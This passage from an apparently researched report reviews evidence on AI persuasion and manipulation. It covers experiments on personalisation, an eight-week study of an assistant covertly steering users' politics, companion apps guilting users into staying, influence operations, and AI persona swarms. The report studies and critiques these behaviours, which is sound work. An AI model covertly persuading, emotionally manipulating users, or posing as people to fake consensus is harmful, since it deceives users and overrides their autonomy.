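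This may also be why personal data helps so little. If the same fact about hospital waiting times persuades a student and a pensioner about equally, telling the chatbot which of them it is talking to won't make it more persuasive.

Changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

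Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with it. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them (nearly seven) inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them (about one) inaccurate.

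The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable, since training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. But someone who hears 22 claims in nine minutes can't check them all, so a campaign could end up deceiving voters without telling its chatbot to lie.

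### Where the figure of 81% comes from

The best-known evidence for personalised AI persuasion comes from an experiment with 900 Americans (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*). Each person spent about ten minutes debating either GPT-4 or another person on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random. Half of the opponents received the other debater's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

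The researchers measured how far people agreed with their opponent's side after the debate. The baseline is a debate against a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with the baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
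| GPT-4 with personal data | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |

An 81.2% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to 64.4%. It doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. The researchers likewise report that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

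The 81.2% figure also reflects two differences, because it compares an AI that has personal data with a human who doesn't. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The original article called this difference statistically significant. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attribute that to a calculation error and say the comparison can't establish that personalisation helped.

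With about 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none, so the corrected result doesn't show that personalisation failed, either. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data argues better than an ordinary person in a short debate, but weak evidence about whether the data was the reason.

Later papers are sometimes unclear about what the 81.2% is measured against. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes the baseline correctly in one place but elsewhere treats the 81.2% as the gain from personalisation and bases its sample size on it. In its experiment, texts that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The similar figure of 81.7% comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language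 Models* (2024), an earlier version, with 820 participants, of Salvi and colleagues' paper.

### Why the studies disagree

Results conflicted even before these experiments. In the 2023 study of political adverts described earlier, by Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues, targeting by a single trait could make adverts 70% more effective, but the benefit depended on the issue. Adverts about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, changed opinions with or without targeting, while adverts about an immigration policy had a clear effect only when targeted.

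*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no benefit from personalisation. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues, tailoring some of them with up to nine facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points on average and a single general message by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't help. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person moved opinion by only 3.1 points, so a campaign with poor data could do better by not targeting.

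These two studies tested different skills. Tappin and colleagues chose between existing adverts after measuring which ones worked on which people. GPT-4 had to guess, without such measurements, what would appeal to, say, a religious woman of 60. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have relied on stereotypes, or that the best argument on these issues was the same for everyone. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that their result is a lower bound for what AI can do, and that better models or methods might do more.

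Studies also measure persuasion differently. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* measured only how persuasive people found the adverts. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that messages tailored to personality and values influenced people's attitudes and stated intentions in marketing, health and politics. Stated intentions are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but they don't show what people went on to do.

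Personalisation may also add more when messages are short, because choosing the right argument matters more when there is room for only a few. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't overwhelm anyone with facts. They suspect that personal data changed which issues it raised rather than how it wrote. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a general message.

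Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 points deserves the most weight because it measures changes in opinion, isolates the effect of personal information and comes from by far the largest sample. But it is an average, mostly across people who gave a researcher a few facts about themselves. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from personalisation based on years of private conversations, or a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

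### Donations and heart rates

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran a test outside politics with real money. They gave Americans a bonus of 10 cents, which they could keep or divide between six cancer charities. Each charity's appeal was a short social media post written by either GPT-4.5 or a human. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different sort of person.

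GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than the human writers in both experiments. In the first (658 participants), its average post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for the average human post. In the second (642 participants), the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%, even though the human writers came from the same population as the readers and could win $10 for a successful post.

Personalisation increased donations only in the second of the two experiments, where tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and general ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. In the first, tailored posts had no clear advantage. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts both times, so GPT-4.5 can't have done better in the second experiment by writing better appeals. The human posts were new, and their writers aimed the tailored ones at people like themselves, which may have helped. The difference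 between the experiments could also be due to chance.

AI might also adapt to a person's reactions from moment to moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In some conversations the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size, secretly in the first half of the session and with their knowledge in the second. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations and in 26% of the others. But in the conversations with data, the researchers also told the chatbot to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so these extra instructions could account for some of the difference. The sample is also so small that the result does little more than justify a larger experiment.

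### AI against campaign adverts

Even if personalisation adds little, AI could still change politics by persuading people better than current campaign methods do. In 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested this by comparing seven models with campaign adverts in two experiments with 19,145 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Some of them had also worked on the earlier chatbot experiment on college fees.

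A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported lower fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, AI reduced support for an increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advert. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advert's screen blank, and the researchers had to estimate its effect by adjusting a result from their earlier study.

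The conversations also contained many more words than a one-minute advert could. In a typical conversation in the second experiment, the chatbot wrote 757 words and the person wrote 68. The result shows that a long AI conversation beats a short advert among people paid to take part, but not that AI would win if people spent the same amount of time on each.

The second experiment tested newer models, without an advert for comparison:

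| Model | Average shift, in percentage points | With instructions to use facts | With plain instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Telling GPT-5 to use facts nearly halved its persuasive effect, which complicates Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion comes from facts. Chen and colleagues examined 4,790 conversations and found that opinions changed more when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, but hardly more when it cited sources and numbers. They didn't assign these tactics at random, so a chatbot may have suggested a petition because the person already seemed to be changing their mind. The effect of an instruction evidently depends on the model, and findings about GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

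Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion about candidates as well as policies in a 2025 *Nature* study of three elections and 12 models. Like Hackenburg and colleagues, they concluded that facts made the models more persuasive. Part of their evidence came from forbidding the models to use facts, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. Lin and colleagues also compared AI with adverts, but they took the advert results from older experiments on other people, so the direct comparison on college fees is better evidence that AI can be more persuasive.

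### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, people discussed or read about a topic the researchers had chosen, but real assistants mostly help with recipes, emails and homework. In the summer of 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could change its users' politics without their noticing.

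They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks in which people got used to the assistant, the researchers divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups:

- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of a universal basic income.
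- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people kept the ordinary assistant but had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income during the final survey.

The assistant's hidden instruction was to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Someone asking about losing a job, for example, might read that a basic income would help, or that it would be a bad idea. The researchers chose this issue because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. They paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. In each group, 81% completed the final survey.

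The survey asked three questions about a basic income. The researchers measured changes in attitude in standard deviations, and also worked out how many people would have changed their vote on a payment of $1,500 a month:

| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
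| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the study rules out a large average effect but can barely distinguish a small one from none. For the hypothetical vote, the interval runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. A shift of 3.7 points would decide many close elections, and the researchers warn that even small effects could matter.

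The models can shift attitudes substantially, so they don't explain the weak result. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one conversation about a basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced one. During the first four weeks, the researchers had also asked people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly told to be positive about social media with half of them. That moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people are already discussing the subject.

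The experiment provides little evidence about personalisation. Participants in every group could bring a profile from their usual AI assistant, so the experiment didn't compare an assistant that had information about its users with one that didn't.

### Why the effect shrank in everyday use

Many people in the group the assistant was trying to persuade never received its message about a basic income. The assistant mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of its conversations with them, and after five weeks just a third had seen it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

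Low exposure explains only part of the roughly tenfold gap. Adjusting for people who never received the assigned argument doubles the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remaining difference must have other causes.

One is probably the amount of persuasive text. In a typical conversation with hidden persuasion, the sentences that named a basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Even they averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the study can't show what dozens would do.

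Persuasion also fades, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a hidden argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the last week. These groups may differ in other ways, because people chose what to talk about, but the pattern fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversations had lost over half their effect after a month.

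Attention also differs between experiments and ordinary use. A person in a survey experiment has agreed to spend several minutes on one political question, while someone who asks an assistant for help with a household budget may skip a remark about government policy. People also seldom raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People who do raise politics tend to follow it closely, which makes them harder to persuade.

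Most survey experiments also leave out competing messages. People hear one side and give their opinion before they can hear a reply from a friend, a newspaper or the other party. Participants in the eight-week experiment could hear other arguments in their daily lives, but few of those would have been about a basic income. Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to work even less well on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election, where voters hear much more from both sides.

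In the large British experiments, personal data added 5% to the persuasive effect. If it did the same in everyday use, a shift of 1 percentage point would become 1.05, or 50 extra votes for every 100,000 people using the assistant. Personal data might be more useful for identifying when someone is worried about their job and willing to discuss it, though these experiments did not test that.

A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues did by training its model to persuade instead of just instructing it, giving it biased sources, or tilting its answers on many issues at once. It could also have the model raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even with the cautious instruction in this experiment, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep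 using it. During the experiment, they used it about as much as the other participants did, but they were being paid to use it. They had also agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary customers.

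## What manipulation has AI produced outside experiments?

Propagandists, election campaigns, criminals and technology companies have used AI to influence people. Few known cases combined manipulation with messages written for one person, and hardly anyone has measured whether these efforts changed people's minds.

| Case | Who received the messages | Tailored to individuals? | What anyone measured |
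|---|---|---|---|
| Russian and Iranian propaganda | Latin Americans; readers of foreign news | No | Articles published, official denials |
| US campaign texts | Voters | Yes, once they reply | Reply rates |
| AI-written phishing emails | Chosen victims | Yes | Clicks on a link |
| Companion apps | People trying to end a chat | Mostly in timing | Engagement after the goodbye |
| Grok in May 2025 | Anyone who used it | No | Nothing about opinions |

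### Russian and Iranian propaganda

In October 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts behind two covert campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Russian operators ran one through the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre had an invented leader, Mia Clark, and real Latin American staff. The staff wrote much of its material and apparently did not know who employed them, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation.

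*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, released during protests in Bolivia, a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government denied this.

The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments, and the operators' own social media posts got little attention. Darren Linvill, a researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*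 (Ahmed, 2026), thinks the outlets accepted the articles because the writing seemed authentic.

Neither campaign seems to have tailored its messages to individuals. Everyone who heard the La Paz recording heard the same one. The Iranian operators came closest to targeting individuals when they pitched articles to editors. Persuading one editor could get them thousands of readers.

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of impact, where most campaigns score 1 or 2. The scale reflects how far claims spread and who reacts to them, not how many people believe them. Bolivia's denial shows that the rumour had spread, but it may also have persuaded people that the rumour was false. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

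It isn't certain that either government was responsible. OpenAI found signs linking the Russian operators to Politology, an organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the Wagner mercenary group. It thought the Iranian operators behaved like a hired company. It also said that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

### Why known campaigns are a biased sample

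OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT, so it mainly catches operators who reveal themselves there. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, from which OpenAI worked out that they controlled the centre. Their updates to their bosses also exposed campaigns not previously linked to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). The people behind an operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

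Even a little use of ChatGPT can expose a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts, but those posts led investigators to its website, where 34 of the 36 articles they checked were copied from other people's work. If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no record of the posts to investigate. Some operators also appear to use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), so each company may see only part of what they do.

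Known campaigns may be unrepresentative in either direction. If the most skilful operators never get caught, the known campaigns understate what AI can do. But known campaigns could also be more successful than average, because a campaign that provokes official denials attracts investigators, while one that nobody reads may go unnoticed.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections, campaigns used AI to text voters. A person usually wrote the first message, and a chatbot took over if the voter replied. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used it because it helped voters feel that someone was listening (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about.

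The chatbot personalises its replies by answering each voter's questions. Campaigns can also use what voters tell it to shape later messages. The exchange becomes deceptive if the chatbot lets the voter believe that a person is writing.

California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that they are using a chatbot, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026). Elsewhere, voters may have no way of knowing that they are talking to one. Companies that sell these chatbots told NPR that their clients don't want publicity, partly because they are unsure how the public would react. That makes it hard to count how many campaigns used chatbots, let alone how many did so without telling voters.

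One of these companies, Vector Political, reported that about 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more messages. So if a campaign texts 100,000 voters, between 500 and 2,000 will have a long conversation. In Chen and colleagues' paid experiments, conversations with the newest models moved opinion by about 15 percentage points. If the campaign's conversations worked as well, it would gain 75 to 300 supporters. The real number is probably much smaller, because those experiments were about policies, and people hold firmer views about parties and candidates.

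Texting also removes one of AI's main advantages, the ability to write long messages. In the paid experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat champion debaters, but it only tied with them when it had to write as briefly and as slowly as they did. Campaign chatbots answer quickly, but they write short messages because few people read long ones.

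There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many votes AI changed in the midterms. To make one, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters to text, then survey both the voters it texted and those it didn't, since ballots are secret. A campaign would have little reason to publish the results if its texts worked.

Many more people asked ordinary AI assistants about the election. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) cite a Pew survey which found that 8% of US adults, or roughly 20 million people, had done so. They mostly wanted facts, such as the date of the election, and seldom asked whom to vote for. But in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes recommended candidates. People using these assistants know they are talking to AI, but not whether its maker has influenced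 the recommendation.

Chatbots' mistakes may have affected more voters than persuasion did. In tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton, which Bode and Groome describe, chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, and less accurate in Spanish. If each of those 20 million people had asked one such question, at least a million would have got a wrong answer. Such mistakes aren't manipulation, but someone who goes to the wrong polling station may still lose their vote.

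### Fraud

Cheap personalised messages are most clearly useful for fraud. Suppose a scam takes $2,000 from one in every thousand people contacted, an average of $2 each. The criminal loses money if research and writing cost $5 a person, but makes $1.90 a person if AI does the work for 10 cents, and can then contact millions.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers manually used ChatGPT to write some messages and had an automated chatbot write others.

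The best figures on how well tailored fraud works come from a 2024 phishing test by Fred Heiding and colleagues. They had AI research 101 volunteers online and write emails to some of them. Others received ordinary mass phishing emails or emails written by human experts. The AI emails got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same as the experts' emails, compared with 12% for the mass emails. Only about 25 people received each kind, so the percentages are imprecise. The tailored emails may also have been better written, so personal data may not explain the whole difference. The test measured clicks, which are only the first step towards losing money.

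Official statistics measure fraud but not how much of it depends on AI. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, including $672 million to romance and similar confidence scams. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote to them, and many never report the crime.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and their makers earn more if people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 users' goodbyes on six popular apps. In 37% of them, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to keep the conversation going, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

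In experiments with 3,300 US adults, the tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics also made them more likely to want to quit the app, which may limit how far a company that wants long-term customers will go. One of the six apps, designed to improve wellbeing, never used such tactics, so a companion chatbot can operate without them.

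These messages don't need a detailed profile of the user. A plea not to leave could work on anyone, and it is effective because it comes just as the person is going. But someone lonely may find it much harder to resist than the average adult in an experiment, and may hear it every night.

Williams and Carroll's simulations showed that a model learning from users' reactions can discover manipulation by itself, so nobody at a company has to write the pleas. A company that rewards its model for long conversations may get the same result, and could then find the manipulation expensive to give up.

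### When the owner steers the chatbot

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, which Velez and colleagues say included baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place and many of Grok's answers appear publicly on the social network X.

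The change was crude and not personalised, but it showed that someone with access to a chatbot's instructions can alter what it tells a very large number of people at once. Governments can also steer chatbots. China's rules for public AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values", which limits what they can say about the ruling party.

A more careful owner might have its assistant bring up politics only when it seemed relevant, as the assistant did in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. The researchers chose universal basic income as the topic partly because AI developers have shown an interest in it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. A company seems more likely to steer users on an issue like this than on abortion, where it has nothing to gain.

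It was easier for the assistant to argue for a basic income than against it. Users it was meant to win over had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for users it was meant to turn against the policy. The effect was also larger on the first group (0.057 standard deviations versus 0.022), though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results. An assistant's owner may therefore have more success promoting ideas that sound like helpful advice. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

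Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and would then risk regulation and a backlash. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from one short experiment on one issue. A company with enough users could also change many votes with a tiny effect. If 30 million voters used an assistant and steering changed the votes of 0.2% of them, that would be 60,000 votes. The experiment was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

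This kind of manipulation is also a problem of concentrated power. A chatbot's owner may need only a few engineers to slant its answers, whereas a newspaper owner who wants to slant the news needs editors and reporters to go along with it. Any reader can see what the newspaper prints, but each chatbot user sees only their own conversations. Users also come to the chatbot for help with something else, so they may be less wary of it than of a campaign advert.

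A company could use this influence to protect its own position. During a parliamentary debate on taxing AI profits, for example, its assistant might mention the tax's costs more often than its benefits. Defeating the tax would leave the company with more money to improve its product and attract more users, whom it could influence in the next debate. There is no evidence that a company has done this, and competition would make it harder, because users could compare answers from different assistants. A government that controlled every assistant in its country would not face this competition.

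### Swarms of AI personas

So far, people have run the known campaigns, using AI as a tool. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, warns of campaigns that would need little human supervision. In a swarm, many AI agents pose as different people, each keeping its own identity and memories. They work towards a shared goal, vary what they write, adapt as people respond, and can operate on several platforms.

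Older networks of fake accounts, or botnets, were often easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time. Agents in a swarm could use local slang, post at irregular hours and talk about football for months before mentioning politics. They could also try many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. They would tailor messages to communities more than to individuals, although an agent could answer each person who replied.

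The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. Suppose 40 residents comment on a plan for a wind farm, with 30 in favour and 10 against. If one operator then adds 50 AI personas that oppose it, 60 of the 90 comments are against the plan. Residents who supported it may start to doubt themselves or stop speaking up. People reasonably give more weight to an opinion they hear from many independent sources, but the 50 personas are all the same source.

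Swarms could also drive people out of public life by harassing them. A journalist might receive thousands of different insults that seem to come from ordinary people and change in response to her replies. A swarm could also influence chatbots by filling the web with false claims that they learn from. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network runs many near-identical websites that attract few human readers, so Schroeder and colleagues think it is already trying to influence chatbots this way.

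The evidence for the separate parts of this argument is fairly good. AI can write convincing propaganda, agents can coordinate in laboratory tests, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Models have also got much better at working in teams since Schroeder and colleagues wrote their article. But the article documents no swarm with all the features they describe, and the campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were nothing like one. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms and governments respond.

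Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election is a reason to be cautious about the forecast. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this is partly because human operators are slow and expensive. That may be right, but an AI swarm would still have to get people's attention. If its posts mainly reached people who already agreed, making them cheaper would not change many minds. Faking consensus might work better in a small forum, where 50 new members can seem like a majority, than on a national platform.

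### Harm to trust

AI propaganda can do damage even if nobody believes it. People who know that many accounts may be fake have less reason to trust the real ones. Stefanie Party, a voter in Ohio who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that she has "no idea who's on the other side". She would be just as suspicious of a text from a real volunteer.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that some propagandists may even want to be exposed, because the news that a campaign was fake also spreads doubt. That doubt can help dishonest politicians too. After the fake recording about the water supply in La Paz, a government caught on a real recording could more easily claim that it was AI. Chatbots are little help in settling such disputes. In tests Ahmed describes, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves.

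US election officials worry most about inaccurate information and the loss of public trust in elections, and less about persuasion, according to survey data that Bode and Groome report. Losing candidates need to accept the result, and they are less likely to do so if their supporters think the count was false. A campaign that makes people doubt the count could therefore do serious harm even if it changes no votes.

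It is hard to tell how much trust AI has already destroyed, because trust in the media, science and government was falling before language models existed. Some suspicion can be useful, since it makes people harder to fool. Schroeder and colleagues see signs that some people are turning to professional journalism and other sources they can hold to account, while others are retreating into private groups, where they meet fewer people who disagree with them.

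## Which policies could reduce these harms?

Each of these harms happens in several steps, so a policy can reduce it without stopping AI from improving. For example, paying people who lose their jobs can keep them out of poverty, even though it doesn't save the jobs.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in a four-sentence open letter that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and could put many people out of work. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

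The letter's signatories include Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, and nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed, according to Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*. So many people could agree to the letter partly because it doesn't mention any particular tax, payment or law. It is good evidence that many kinds of economists are worried, but it doesn't help a government choose between policies.

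### Cash payments

Cash helps people who lose their jobs pay the rent. The best evidence on how people respond to regular payments is *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial by OpenResearch, the non-profit that Sam Altman chairs. For three years, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois and had low incomes. Their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payments raised it by about 40%.

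Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share of them in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners also worked fewer hours. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. Since recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, their households were still about $8,200 a year better off.

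The recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and their periods without work lasted 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. They reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but not in the second or third. OpenResearch adds that cash alone can't solve problems such as chronic illness or a lack of childcare.

The trial suggests that most people would not stop working if they had a basic income of this size. It also gives little evidence that cash helps people find better jobs. But it can't show what would happen if AI made jobs scarce. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly during the trial, and most recipients could add the money to a wage. Someone who lost a $50,000 job would find it much harder to live on $12,000 a year. On the other hand, it would matter less if recipients worked fewer hours, because other people would want the work.

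The main drawback is the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. A negative income tax would be cheaper because it pays only people on low incomes. A government might guarantee $12,000 a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earned $10,000 would then get $7,000, and anyone who earned $24,000 or more would get nothing. But low earners would keep only half of any extra pay, which would give them less reason to work.

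*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 policies and recommends a negative income tax as the foundation. A group of AI agents did the assessment, so it is closer to an opinion than to trial evidence. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks that existing welfare programmes could support people who lose work. Most Americans have no paid work at any given time, including children, pensioners and full-time carers, and public programmes already support many of them. Bruenig adds that more productive technology makes such programmes easier to afford. This is true for a country as a whole, but its government still has to collect the money.

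### Public jobs

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, would rather intervene earlier, by helping people who lose their jobs find new ones. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects that plans for a basic income accept permanent joblessness instead of fighting it. Work also gives people purpose and company, and workers can bargain for higher pay when employers are short of staff. Sperling fears that paying everyone equally would use up the money governments need to create jobs. Irwin and Brown report that the new jobs would be in areas with unmet needs, such as caregiving, education and public services.

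In the earlier formula, unemployment settles at 14.3% if 2% of workers lose their jobs each month and 12% of the unemployed find one. If public employers hired another 12% of the unemployed each month, and those jobs lasted as long as others, unemployment would settle at 7.7%.

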